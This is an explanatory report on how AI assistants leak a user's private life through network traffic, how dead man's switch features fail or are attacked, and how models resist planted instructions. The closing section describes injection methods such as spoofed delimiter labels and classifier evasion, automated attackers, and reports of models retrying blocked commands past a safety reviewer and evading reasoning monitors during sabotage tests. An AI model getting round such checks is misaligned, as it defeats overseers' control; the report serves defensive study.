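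All these results predate the vendors' fixes. McDonald and Bar Or began notifying the companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI responded with protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied.

The fixes did not fully solve the problem. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up a chatbot and found full protection in only one. The attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations along with their traffic. Software then finds the recordings most similar to the victim's traffic, and a language model writes a conversation that would fit that traffic and keeps refining it. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in each conversation. The attacker has to know which application the victim uses. Medical and legal conversations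 also have a fairly predictable vocabulary, so Lena's varied chats with her assistant would probably be harder to reconstruct.

### Recognising what an agent is doing

An agent that uses tools produces more distinctive network traffic patterns than a chatbot. A web search produces a burst of data, a pause and then a summary, whereas creating an image produces a short description, a long wait and a large download. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, used such patterns to recognise five kinds of activity with 94% accuracy and to tell 50 specialised agents apart with 87% accuracy.

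They then tried to infer the user's occupation from the mix of agents. The correct occupational group, out of 12, was among the top three guesses for 74% of simulated users in jobs where AI is common, and for 59% across all jobs. For 49 real people, it was among the top three for 69%, based on which agents they preferred to use. Random guessing would achieve 25%. This method has less information about someone who relies on one general assistant for everything, as Lena does, although the pattern of activities is still visible.

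*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) covers both chatbots and teams of agents. From the traffic of a chatbot's answers, a classifier identified which of six kinds of request the user had made in 67% of cases, compared with 17% by guessing. With teams of agents, it identified which of ten kinds of task they were working on in 85% to 86% of cases. The paper's abstract gives higher figures, 76.7% for chatbots and 90.7% for teams. With the traffic of just one agent in the team, the classifier was right in 67% to 78% of cases.

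The test conditions favoured the attacker because the researchers ran small open models on their own server and the classifier only had to choose from a list of tasks it had trained on. When the agents divided the work differently than they had in training, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. *Detecting Shadow AI* notes that, in practice, an observer needs a place on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and gets only a probable answer. An internet provider or a government could meet these requirements more easily than a neighbour.

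### The websites an agent visits

Where the assistant runs determines what people near Lena can observe. Muse and dots open web pages from their providers' data centres, so anyone monitoring the hotel network sees only the exchange with Lena's phone. An OpenClaw assistant on her home computer opens every page over her home connection. This setup keeps her files at home for privacy, but it shows her internet provider a good deal about what the assistant reads.

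*Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a language model can reconstruct a user's question from the domains a research agent visits. The agent visits 70 to 140 domains for a single question, such as those of clinics, support forums and medical journals. Encryption hides the pages, but the domain names usually remain visible when the computer looks up an address or opens a connection. The researchers gave the model the list of domains and a few worked examples.

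The reconstructions captured the purpose of a question better than its details. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.77 for purpose, 0.74 for field and 0.52 for meaning. Adding the timing of the visits did not consistently improve them. This main test used only 20 questions.

The researchers also tried to infer 32 traits of invented users from a week of browsing, and recovered up to 19 of them fairly accurately. Three sessions typically exposed 6 to 10 traits, and seven sessions exposed 12 to 14. Religion and marital status scored between 0.73 and 0.77. Some of the highest scores were for traits that are easy to guess. The model scored 0.90 on whether someone was a military veteran, but guessing "no" would be right for most people.

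*PersonaFingerprint* (2026) infers browsing styles from encrypted traffic without using any addresses. Its users were also simulated, by language models with different personas, and accuracy rose quickly as the attacker collected more examples of each persona. An assistant that runs every half hour would steadily supply such examples.

### Watch lists, replies and reactions

Someone who can't see Lena's traffic may still see what her assistant does. The examples below follow from how such assistants work, but the traffic studies did not measure them.

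An assistant's watch list, the set of topics or pages it checks regularly, can reveal its user's interests. If Lena's assistant opens a town's small news site 48 times a day, the site's owner can tell that someone has a lasting interest in that town. The owner may not be able to tell that it is Lena unless the assistant logs in or connects from an address linked to her. Checks that start in March and stop after the second week of April may also reveal the dates of a trip.

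The assistant may even reveal an interest before Lena asks about it. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProAct, an assistant that predicts what its user will need and searches for it during idle time. This reduced the exchanges needed to complete a task by about 15%. If such an assistant inferred that Lena might be pregnant and looked up clinics overnight, its searches would reveal that guess to a search company, even if the guess was wrong.

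The timing of page visits can reveal Lena's daily routine. OpenClaw skips background runs outside the hours its owner has set, so a nightly gap in the traffic shows roughly when she sleeps, and a shift in the gap may mean she has changed time zones. If the assistant's regular checks continue from her home for a week while all other traffic stops, she is probably away, which would be useful to a burglar.

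Anyone who writes to the user can see the assistant's automatic replies. A reply that gives her return date reveals that she is away, and more discreet replies can still reveal her schedule over time. If the assistant handles meeting requests, a stranger who asks for a different hour each day and notes every refusal will gradually map her working week. If all the replies arrive just after the hour and half hour, the stranger also learns that the assistant wrote them.

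A visible reaction to the news can reveal a secret plan. Suppose an official thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a certain reporter intends to visit a certain city. When unrest breaks out there, an assistant that knows of such a plan reschedules the reporter's other appointments within an hour in 80% of cases. Reporters without such a plan reschedule in that hour only 2% of the time. If the official has an appointment with the reporter and receives a request to move it, the chance that the reporter has the plan becomes

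(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 29%.

If the same thing happens after a second, separate report, the chance rises to about 94%. The numbers are invented, but they show why repeated reactions reveal so much. The official could also plant a report as a test instead of waiting for real unrest.

### Collecting and revealing less

A simple inequality sets a limit on all these leaks. Talebirad and colleagues use S for the user's situation, H for everything the assistant has observed and A for what it does. I stands for mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. They point out that

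I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H).

They use this inequality to argue that an assistant can't tailor its help to facts it has never observed. The inequality also limits what others can learn, because the assistant's actions can't reveal more about Lena's situation than its observations contained. If it never receives any information about her medical appointments, nobody can infer them from its actions.

An assistant that collects less data can do less. If Lena showed it only whether she is free or busy, it couldn't mention the scan to her editor, but it also couldn't leave her time to get to the hospital. Sharing her city but not her exact position would be enough for the news but not for a taxi. Reducing the amount of data without changing the kind may achieve little, since PRIVA-SEE made revealing guesses from ten photos at most.

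An instruction to protect privacy interferes less with the models' work. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, it reduced the share of tasks that the models completed properly by at most 2.3 percentage points. Lena should probably use one, although it leaves many hints in place. For notes, Dash proposes a tool that suggests another wording when a chatbot is about to draw a sensitive inference from what the user has written, and warns the user first. Users would have to edit their words as they type, and the tool can't help with mail that other people have written.

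### Padding, batching and delays

Providers can make packet sizes less informative by padding packets with meaningless data of random length. They can also batch several tokens into one packet, or send fake packets between the real ones. McDonald and Bar Or tested all three on versions of GPT-4o-mini, which was especially hard to protect.

| Measure | Attack score before | Attack score after | Main cost |
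|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times as much traffic |

McDonald and Bar Or judged that padding probably removes the practical risk from current methods, even though the remaining scores look high, because even a small loss of accuracy produces many false alarms when the topic is rare. Batching worked much better on most other models. NetEcho's success on protected services is a reason to be less confident.

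Background runs should be easier to protect than chats, because nobody is waiting to read the words as they appear. The provider could send each answer in one piece, padded to one of a few standard sizes. An observer would then see a single message of, say, 8 kilobytes whether the assistant had found nothing or written a page. The padding would use some extra data, and the sequence of tool calls would still be visible on a home connection.

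Delays are harder to get right. *Mirage* (2026) addresses a different timing leak, in which a model server reuses stored work when two requests begin with the same text. The second request gets its first word sooner, so one customer can test what another has recently sent. Mirage delays the whole answer by the same amount. Delaying only the first word isn't enough, because the server keeps producing the rest in the meantime. If t is the true waiting time and τ is a time drawn from requests that had no stored work to reuse, the customer waits for the longer of the two, max(t, τ). Versions that added less delay left detectable differences among the slowest answers, so the final design uses longer waits.

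Small random delays in an assistant's schedule have a similar weakness, because an observer can average them out. Suppose the first run of the day follows Lena's alarm by a random 0 to 20 minutes. One observation gives the time of her alarm with a typical error of about 6 minutes, but averaging 25 mornings reduces the error to just over 1 minute. A fixed schedule that doesn't depend on her alarm would reveal nothing about when she gets up, but the assistant would also run on mornings when she has no use for it.

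Delaying a visible reaction hides its cause only if other explanations become plausible in the meantime. If the reporter's assistant waits until evening to move appointments, the official can't easily tell which of the day's events caused the change. But waiting leaves the reporter with worse appointment times to choose from, and it could be dangerous in an emergency.

### A broad feed in place of targeted queries

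Lena's assistant could download a large international news feed every half hour and pick out the relevant stories itself. Her internet provider and the publisher would see the same request from her as from every other subscriber, wherever she was planning to go. This protects her only if the feed includes the full articles. If it contains only headlines and the assistant opens the three about one city, those requests reveal her interest.

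Jeong and colleagues tested a related measure by limiting the number of domains their agent's research drew on. With only 10% of the domains, the attacker's score for inferring the question's purpose fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while the quality of the agent's reports stayed almost the same. Many of the visits had therefore helped the attacker while adding little to the reports. At 2%, the score fell to 0.35, but the reports became noticeably worse.

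Jeong and colleagues also had the agent research decoy questions alongside the real one. One decoy reduced the score for purpose to 0.61, and five reduced it to 0.57. Decoys that suggested a different kind of person made occupational traits about a quarter harder to infer, but had no effect on behavioural ones. Each decoy is a full research task, so using five means roughly six times the browsing. A virtual private network, which sends all traffic through another company's server, hides the domains from the internet provider far more thoroughly, though that company can then see them. Jeong and colleagues consider protections at that level the only robust ones.

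A broad feed costs more to process because the model has to read hundreds of articles that Lena doesn't need, unless a simple keyword filter on her computer removes most of them first. The feed may also miss a small local site that is the first to report a road closure. Without a filter, the assistant also reads far more text by strangers, any of which could contain a false claim or a planted instruction.

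## What goes wrong when an assistant acts on a missed check-in?

The most serious trigger Lena has given her assistant is a missed evening check-in. She may be hurt, but she may also be asleep, at the cinema or in a hotel with bad wifi, and the assistant receives nothing in any of these cases. Asking her doesn't settle the matter, because she may not be able to answer if she is in real trouble.

### From silence to a message

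Alcazar's *Digital dead man's switch* (2026), from a company that sells such a switch, describes the sequence that most digital dead man's switches follow. The user chooses how often to check in, such as daily or monthly, and how much silence counts as a problem. The user also names recipients and prepares something for each, such as a letter, a file or instructions. When a check-in is overdue, the software sends reminders. A grace period follows, during which the user can stop the process by responding. If the user doesn't respond, the software sends what the user prepared. An assistant could also cancel bookings, close accounts or move money.

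### How Apple holds back the key

Check In, a feature of the iPhone's Messages app, tells a friend if the user doesn't arrive somewhere or doesn't respond when a timer ends. The friend can then see where the user's phone is, but neither the friend nor Apple can see this beforehand. Apple's *Check In security* explains how it works for a journey:

1. The friend receives a message with the destination. The user's phone creates an encryption key and an access token for downloading data. It sends the key in a second message, but Apple's servers hold that message back. Only the friend's device can open it, so Apple can't use the key.
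2. During the journey, the phone regularly records details such as its location and battery level, encrypts them with the key and uploads them. Apple now stores data that it can't read.
3. As long as the phone is making progress, it keeps sending signals that postpone the release of the held message. Apple calls these signals heartbeats, but they don't involve an AI model.
4. If the phone is off or loses its connection, the signals stop and Apple's servers deliver the key when the time runs out. The friend's device checks that enough time has passed since the last signal, and the server checks again before it hands over the data.
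5. If the phone is still connected but isn't getting closer to the destination, it asks the user to respond. Without a response, the friend receives both the key and the access token, and can download the data.
6. If the user ends the session, which requires authentication, the servers delete the data and the held message.

A broken phone can't call for help, so the phone repeatedly postpones a release that will happen if the phone stops postponing it. An OpenClaw assistant on Lena's home computer, however, can't send an alert unless the computer is working when the alert is due.

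Apple's *Use Check In for Messages on iPhone* says the user has 15 minutes to answer the prompt in step 5, and warns that a lost phone looks the same as a user who isn't responding. Users choose in advance how much the friend sees. The "Limited" setting shares location, battery and signal. "Full" adds the route and the places where the user last unlocked the phone and took off their watch. After an alert, updates can continue for up to 24 hours, and both people's devices keep the information for up to seven days. If an alert is sent in error, Apple's *Check In & Privacy* suggests ending the session and contacting the friend.

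### Daily taps and monthly emails

The Chinese app Sileme ("Are You Dead?"), now called Demumu in English, has users tap a button every day. As of January 2026, it alerted an emergency contact when a user missed two check-ins in a row, according to Global Voices' *Viral app ‘Are You Dead Yet?’ unveils the anxiety and pain* (2026). The alert is an email, and Moonscape Technologies' *Demumu* states that the app doesn't ask for the user's location. Many users live alone and fear that nobody would notice their death for days. Jamie Gartner, who uses a similar app called Snug Safety, told NPR that she worried most about what would happen to her two dogs and two cats (Michigan Public's *Here's why people say they're using 'Are You Dead?'* (2026)).

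LastSignal is a free program that people run on their own server to deliver letters they have written in advance. The electronics site Hackaday reported in February 2026 that it emails the user once a month by default. If the user misses check-ins, it sends several reminders, waits for a grace period, and then leaves a final period when one click can still cancel the delivery.

| | Check In | Demumu | LastSignal |
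|---|---|---|---|
| Sign that all is well | Arrival, or an answer to a prompt | A daily tap | An answer to an email, monthly by default |
| Silence before an alert | Minutes | Days | Weeks or longer |
| What the contact receives | Location and details about the phone | An email | Letters written in advance |
| Cost of a false alarm | A worried friend who knows where the user is | A worried friend | A farewell letter from someone who is alive |

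The long wait suits LastSignal because a farewell letter isn't urgent and is hard to take back. But a Hackaday reader pointed out that a switch on a home server may never go off, because the power or internet company could cut service after a couple of unpaid bills, before the software had counted enough missed check-ins.

### How often the alarm is false

Suppose that Lena misses 3% of her daily check-ins for harmless reasons. That comes to

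365 × 0.03 ≈ 11 a year.

If the assistant wrote to her sister each time, the sister would get a false alarm almost every month and would probably stop taking them seriously. The obvious remedy is to wait for three missed check-ins in a row. If each miss is independent of the others, this happens by chance only

365 × 0.03³ ≈ 0.01 times a year,

or about once a century.

But missed check-ins tend to come together, because whatever stops Lena from sending one often lasts for days. A single four-day trip without a connection each year brings the rate back to one false alarm a year. If she has a real emergency once in 50 years, or 0.02 times a year, the chance that an alarm is real is

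0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 1.01) ≈ 2%.

The table compares four rules, counting each unbroken run of missed check-ins as at most one alarm.

| Missed check-ins before an alarm | False alarms a year without the trip | False alarms a year with the trip | Chance that an alarm is real, with the trip | Time from emergency to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 11 | 12 | 0.2% | Up to 1 day |
| Two | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5% | 1 to 2 days |
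| Three | 0.01 | 1 | 2% | 2 to 3 days |
| Five | Almost none | 0.06 | 25% | 4 to 5 days |

Waiting for five missed check-ins avoids a false alarm during the trip, unless Lena also misses the day before or after. But it also means nobody would check on her for four or five days, which is far too long if she has fallen and can't reach a phone.

A better solution is to pause the switch for the trip. Without the trip, an alarm after three misses is real about 67% of the time. An assistant that reads Lena's calendar could suggest the pause, which Demumu can't do. But it should never pause the switch based on the calendar alone, because a stranger could then disable it by sending her an invitation to a four-day event. The pause also needs an end date, so that the switch can still raise an alarm if she gets into trouble on a remote hike and doesn't return.

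### OpenClaw as a dead man's switch

Several OpenClaw skills already turn the assistant into a dead man's switch. Once a day, Last Words checks when the user last chatted with the assistant. It warns the user after 10 and 20 days without a chat, and after 30 days it emails a final message to their parents or other loved ones. If the user had switched to a different assistant and missed the warnings, the skill would send the message even though they were alive. The skill's instructions also contradict their own 30-day schedule by directing the assistant to tell the user, in Chinese, that the message goes out after half a month.

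Afterself gives the assistant far more power. If its owner sends no message for 72 hours, the assistant asks for a sign of life. After another 24 hours without a reply, it writes to the owner's trusted contacts, so a four-day trip offline is enough to trigger those messages. The assistant treats words such as "fine" or "yes" in the contacts' replies as signs that the owner is alive, and words such as "no" or "worried" as signs of absence. A reply like "No, she's fine" contains both, but the assistant is supposed to ask again when a reply is unclear, and a good model would probably understand this one anyway.

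More seriously, Afterself also goes ahead if no contact replies before a deadline. It can then send the owner's messages, close accounts, post on social media and start a cryptocurrency transfer. If Lena's sister and editor were on holiday during her trip, she could come home to find her accounts closed. The skill's listing showed one weekly install, so few people are exposed to this design.

A third skill has even fewer safeguards. ClawHub's *Dead Or Not* (2026), an automated review from OpenClaw's skill directory, found that it emails an emergency contact when the user doesn't reply, without a set waiting time or a way to confirm that the user is really unresponsive.

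No published test seems to measure how well an AI assistant handles missed check-ins. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests whether AI companions make false promises, comes closest. In one scenario, a flood victim is about to switch off their phone and asks the companion to watch the county's alert line overnight and act for them. GPT-5.6 Luna said in all three rounds of the conversation that it couldn't, and suggested keeping the phone on long enough to check for alerts. This was the right answer for a chatbot that runs only when someone writes to it. Lena's assistant can watch an alert line overnight, so its answer would have to depend on whether its schedule, connection and permissions were in order.

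Some AI companions already message users who have gone quiet. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of the code of twelve companion and memory projects, describes one in which the model may propose a message once the time since the user's last message passes a threshold. A mistake there sends the user an unwanted message, which is much less serious than a false alarm to the user's family.

### When the assistant's activity looks like the user's

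An assistant can also hide a real emergency by continuing to work. In October 2025 police in Spain found the body of a man who had been dead in his flat for about 15 years. Ghana News Agency's *Spanish man found dead in his flat after 15 years* (2025) reported that nobody had noticed partly because his bills continued to be paid. These automatic payments made him seem alive, and an assistant that also answers mail and moves appointments would do so more convincingly.

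Software can make this mistake too. Because OpenClaw delivers its heartbeat prompt as a user message, a switch that only looks for the latest user message could reset its timer every half hour and never trigger. OpenClaw marks these messages in its transcript, so a developer can exclude them.

Account activity can be just as misleading. Google's Inactive Account Manager shares a user's data with chosen people after a long absence, which it detects from sign-ins, Gmail use and Android phones' automatic check-ins, among other signals (Google). A phone left on its charger might keep sending some of these signals after its owner has died. An assistant that works in the user's mailbox might also make the account look active.

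An assistant's replies may also mislead people into thinking its owner is safe. Suppose Lena has an accident at six and her assistant answers a routine email from her editor at eight. When the switch messages the editor at ten to check whether anyone has heard from Lena, the editor, who thinks Lena wrote the email, says yes. Afterself can also reply in the owner's voice after the switch has been triggered, although it labels the start of such conversations unless the owner has disabled the label.

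For these reasons, the switch should count something as a check-in only if Lena does it deliberately and the assistant can't do it for her, such as tapping a button after unlocking her phone with her face. The assistant should label its automatic replies, and it should ask contacts whether they have seen Lena or spoken to her, since a message is weak evidence that she is safe.

### Blocked check-ins

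An attacker who wants to trigger the switch can stop Lena's check-ins from arriving. It might be enough to steal her phone, or to take over her mailbox and delete the reminders before she reads them. LastSignal's *Security Model* states that an attacker who controls the user's email account can trigger or cancel a delivery but can't read the encrypted letters.

Dead Or Not keeps the time of the user's last sign of life in an ordinary file, and ClawHub's review warns that a change to this file could cause a false alert. A planted instruction might get the assistant to change it, so an attacker may not need access to the user's phone or mailbox.

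A switch can put its owner in danger. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from US intelligence, reportedly arranged for the rest to become readable if anything happened to him, so that the US government would have a reason not to kill him. The security expert Schneier (2013), in *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch*, objected that someone else might kill Snowden to get the documents released. Readers replied that the US government would then have a reason to protect him from everyone else. That may be true for someone a powerful government is watching, but nobody has a comparable reason to protect Lena. If her switch would publish an unfinished investigation, a rival of the people she is investigating would gain from keeping her offline for a few days.

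A longer grace period makes this harder, since the attacker has to block her for longer, but it also delays help in a real emergency.

### Forged and coerced check-ins

Someone who has harmed Lena would want the switch to stay silent. Afterself treats any message from its owner's account as a check-in, so a thief with the unlocked phone could reset the timer with one word. The thief could also pretend to be a trusted contact, because Afterself stands down as soon as one contact reports the owner is alive. Apple's authentication requirement stops a stranger who finds the phone, but a violent partner can get past it by holding the phone up to Lena's face.

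Cryptography can't fully solve this. *Anonymously Publishing Liveness Signals with Plausible Deniability* (Sonntag, Mayrhofer and Rass, 2023) presents a system for whistleblowers to prove at intervals that they are alive. The whistleblower and a trusted verifier remember a shared secret. The whistleblower's phone uses it to calculate a new signal each time and posts the signal to an anonymous server, where the verifier checks for it. The calculation can't be reversed, so someone who captures the phone can't reproduce earlier signals. After a chosen number of missing signals, the verifier assumes that the whistleblower is dead and may publish a package of documents.

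The verifier can confirm only that someone who knows the secret was recently active. If captors force the whistleblower to reveal all the secrets correctly, they can produce every future signal themselves.

### What an alert gives away

The alert can help an attacker. If Lena's sister is sent a message that Lena has missed three check-ins, anyone who can read the sister's mail learns that Lena may be alone and in trouble, or at least away from home. An alert from Check In also shows where Lena's phone is, so someone with access to her friend's phone could disable Lena's connection during a journey and wait for her location to arrive.

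LastSignal's server stores when and how often the user checks in. Even without an alert, a change in that pattern may reveal the user's absence to the server's owner, as network traffic and automatic replies can. Demumu avoids part of this problem by not collecting the user's location, but then the contact doesn't know where to send help.

### Silence combined with news

Suppose Lena misses one check-in on an evening when the news reports an attack in the city she is visiting. A person would take this more seriously than an ordinary missed check-in, and a language model that reads both the news and her check-ins could do the same. Demumu would wait until she missed another day.

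The size of the effect depends on how often people fall silent for harmless reasons during an attack. Lena's chance of an emergency on an ordinary day is 1 in 18,250, so after one missed check-in the chance that something is wrong is about 0.2%. Now suppose that a real attack gives her a 1 in 500 chance of being badly hurt. If harmless misses stayed at 3%, the chance that her silence meant an injury would be

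0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.03) ≈ 6%.

But phone networks may be overloaded after an attack, and a reporter may be too busy to check in. If the chance of a harmless miss rises to 20%, the result is

0.002 ÷ (0.002 + 0.998 × 0.2) ≈ 1%.

These numbers are invented, but the direction is realistic. The attack makes her silence more worrying, but it also adds a new innocent explanation for it. A model that accounted for only the first effect would be far too confident that something is wrong.

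News can still reduce false alarms. The assistant could act after one missed check-in when there is an attack nearby and wait for three at other times. If attacks happened near Lena on two evenings a year, the faster rule would cause about 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 false alarms a year, compared with 11 if it applied every day. But news should only shorten the wait. If the assistant required an alarming report before acting, it would miss emergencies that aren't in the news, such as a fall in a hotel bathroom.

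An attacker could easily trigger this rule with a planted report. Lena misses about 11 check-ins a year anyway and will certainly miss one during a long evening flight, so the attacker doesn't have to block one and can just publish a false story during that flight. The story and the missed check-in would look like independent evidence, even though the attacker timed the story to coincide with the missed check-in. If the assistant requires confirmation from independent outlets, the attacker also has to get past that check.

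False news can also stop a real alarm. A false report that the city's mobile network has failed would seem to explain Lena's silence, so the assistant might wait until morning. A false note in long-term memory that Lena often goes offline at weekends could have the same effect.

A fixed rule can limit both attacks. The rule lets the assistant ask Lena and her contacts sooner when the news is alarming, but not release anything because of the news alone. It lets the assistant change the wording of an alert when the news is reassuring, but not cancel or postpone the alert. As a result, the assistant will sometimes bother the editor when the network really is down.

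### Small steps first

If an alarm has a 2% chance of being real, acting immediately makes sense only if a delay in a real emergency would do more than 49 times as much harm as acting on a false alarm. Asking the editor "Have you heard from Lena today?" easily meets this threshold because asking unnecessarily does almost no harm, but publishing her notes would almost never meet it.

Snug Safety's paid plan first calls the user, then the contacts, and asks the emergency services for a wellness check only if it can't reach anyone, according to Gordon's comparison of check-in apps in *Alfie and Me*. Lena's assistant could likewise try her on a second channel, then ask her editor whether anyone has spoken to her, and give her hotel's address only to a contact who is going to look for her.

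As with news reports, the assistant should take reversible steps first. It might prepare a flight cancellation without submitting it, or lock an account without closing it. LastSignal lets users set a delay of up to a year for each recipient. The email goes out at once, but the recipient can't decrypt the letter until the delay has passed.

### A person who can confirm

A commenter on Hackaday's article described a friend in the desert who had built a small device with a 48-hour timer. When the friend didn't reset it, the device only had to alert one person. That person called the commenter, who flew out and found the friend on a mountainside with a broken leg.

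A contact who lives nearby can settle most false alarms by knocking on the door. Kenneth Badertscher, a widower in Arizona, and two neighbours in his building act as one another's contacts on Snug Safety. Lena's sister is less useful while Lena is abroad, so Lena might add a colleague or friend in each city she visits.

The risk also depends on what a trusted contact is allowed to do. In LastSignal, a trusted contact can delay delivery of the user's letters by confirming that the user is alive, but can't read them. A contact who is mistaken or under pressure can therefore hold up a letter but can't expose its contents.

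We Need API Liability's *Dead Man's Switch Autonomous Agents* argues for a stricter rule. It imagines a company founder, Alice, whose AI agent is set to act if she gives no sign of life for seven days. Alice dies, and the agent locks out her employees, moves the company's money and publishes confidential documents. Under the proposed rule, a living, accountable person would have to sign for each such action, and without one the system should enter a safe state.

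This is a good rule for money and documents. But if it also applied to a simple alert, Lena could lie injured while the assistant waited for a signature. The safe default is to send a message asking someone to look for her.

### Duress codes

A duress code looks like a normal check-in but signals that someone is forcing the user to send it. Lena might have one PIN for "all is well" and another that shows the same confirmation on her phone while alerting her editor. A whistleblower using Sonntag and colleagues' design could do something similar by giving captors a false shared secret. The server accepts the resulting signals, but they fail the verifier's check, and after enough failures the verifier treats the whistleblower as dead.

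This works only if the user remembers the code under stress and the captor doesn't guess that there is one. It also does nothing for someone who is unconscious. Storing the code in the assistant's long-term memory would also expose it to a thief or to anyone who could plant an instruction, so ordinary software should check it outside the model's context. The assistant's visible behaviour must also stay the same, since a sudden question about whether Lena is safe would alert her captor.

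### Encryption until release

Encryption keeps prepared messages private until the switch goes off. LastSignal encrypts each letter in the user's browser so only the recipient's passphrase can unlock it. An attacker who copies the server's database gets unreadable text but can try to guess the passphrase. By LastSignal's estimate, 1,000 graphics processors would take about three years to guess eight random lowercase letters and would take trillions of years to guess six random words.

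Afterwords (2026), another self-hosted switch, can split the key to the messages among several trustees. If the user requires more than one share to recover the messages, no trustee can open them early alone. But if too many trustees lose their shares or can't be reached, the remaining shares won't be enough to open the messages.

None of this prevents a false alarm, and once a recipient has opened a letter, Lena can't make it secret again. Encryption also works best for text she has finished in advance, because an assistant that writes a new alert from her mail and calendar has to read both. The assistant doesn't need to read her location or hold the key to it. Her phone could encrypt the location for a chosen contact and upload it regularly, as in Check In.

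## How well can models and filters resist planted instructions?

Encrypting Lena's location limits what a hijacked assistant can reveal, but the assistant still has to read her mail. Any email may contain an instruction to change the check-in file or to search for the name of a source. Ideally, the model would ignore the instruction and carry on with its work. Developers have tried several ways to do this, and the best models of late 2026 resist far more attacks than those of a year earlier, but some still succeed.

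### Training a model to ignore strangers

The most direct method is to train the model on attacks. A developer gives the model practice tasks, such as summarising an inbox where one email contains a planted instruction, and rewards it for finishing the task without following that instruction. After many such tasks, the model also becomes less likely to follow planted instructions it hasn't seen before.

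Developers combine this with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. The model company's rules come first, followed by those of the app's developer and then the user's requests. Text from a web page or an email has no authority of its own. For example, an app's developer can write a policy on when the model must ask for confirmation, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI trains its models to follow such policies. (A system card is a developer's report on the safety tests of a new model.)

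OpenAI tests this ranking against two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override rules that rank above their own requests. In an indirect attack, someone else plants text to redirect the assistant. Lena has no reason to attack her own assistant, so only the indirect score matters to her, and it is usually the lower of the two. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that this OpenAI model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks in October. The score in the title means that 2.87% of indirect attacks succeeded.

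A model could also get a good score by refusing every request in an email, but then it couldn't register Lena for a conference. OpenAI checked for this when it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks, and found that the model's normal abilities hadn't declined.

### Marking untrusted text

The wrapper can mark outside text before the model reads it. The simplest way is to put a label before and after each email and tell the model not to follow instructions between the labels. An attacker who knows the closing label can write it in the middle of an email, so the rest appears to be outside the marked area. The wrapper can prevent this by choosing a new random label each time. It can also change the text, for instance by putting an unusual character between words, which lets the model recognise outside text even in the middle of a long page.

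The model may still follow an instruction in marked text, because the labels are ordinary tokens. The wrapper also needs a record of where the text came from. It has one when the mail tool returns a message, but not when it loads a note that the assistant saved without its source.

### Separate filters

A classifier is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks each email or web page for signs of an attack. Developers can update it for new kinds of attack without retraining the main model. However, attackers can word their emails to get past it, as happened in the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot. Classifiers are also poor at spotting attacks that don't look like commands, as Torres and colleagues found using misleading emails.

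A stricter classifier catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless content. If it wrongly blocks one harmless item in 200 and Lena's assistant reads 400 items a day, she loses about two messages or articles a day. She may never find out, because nobody watches the assistant while it runs in the background.

In February 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 resisted planted instructions while operating a computer through its graphical interface. According to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without Anthropic's extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The safeguards therefore reduced the success rate by only about a quarter.

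A filter can also check the assistant's next action instead of the text it has read. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. The first model may then try to get around the refusal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

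OpenAI also monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever it uses tools. In OpenAI's internal version, the monitors also read the model's written reasoning. But Astra has more control over that reasoning than its predecessor had, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when testers told it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. An attacker could conceivably plant an instruction to carry out the same kinds of sabotage.

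### Automated attackers

Human testers can't invent enough attacks to train a model, so developers now use AI for this too. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker that looked for ways to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger one in July. GPT-Red is a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, in four steps:

1. OpenAI sets up a realistic task and decides what GPT-Red can change, such as the body of an email or a banner on a web page. It also defines what counts as a successful attack.
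2. GPT-Red writes a planted instruction, observes how the defending model reacts and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The defending model earns one when it resists the attack and finishes its original task.
4. As the defending models improve, GPT-Red has to find new kinds of attack to keep earning rewards.

By the end of this training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it attacked, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a copy of an earlier attack contest, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers succeeded in 13%. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

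The training worked well against the attacks GPT-Red discovered. An early version of GPT-Red found one type that uses fake text in the style of a model's private reasoning. These attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more on GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked on Sol. However, a model is likely to do best against an attacker it has trained with, so tests by other attackers are a better guide to how it will handle a stranger's email.

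### Results for recent models

The table shows how often indirect attacks succeeded in tests of recent models. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red come from an August update that TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | One | 0.21% |
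| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-Red's indirect attacks | One | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's collected attacks | Up to 15 | 8.5% |
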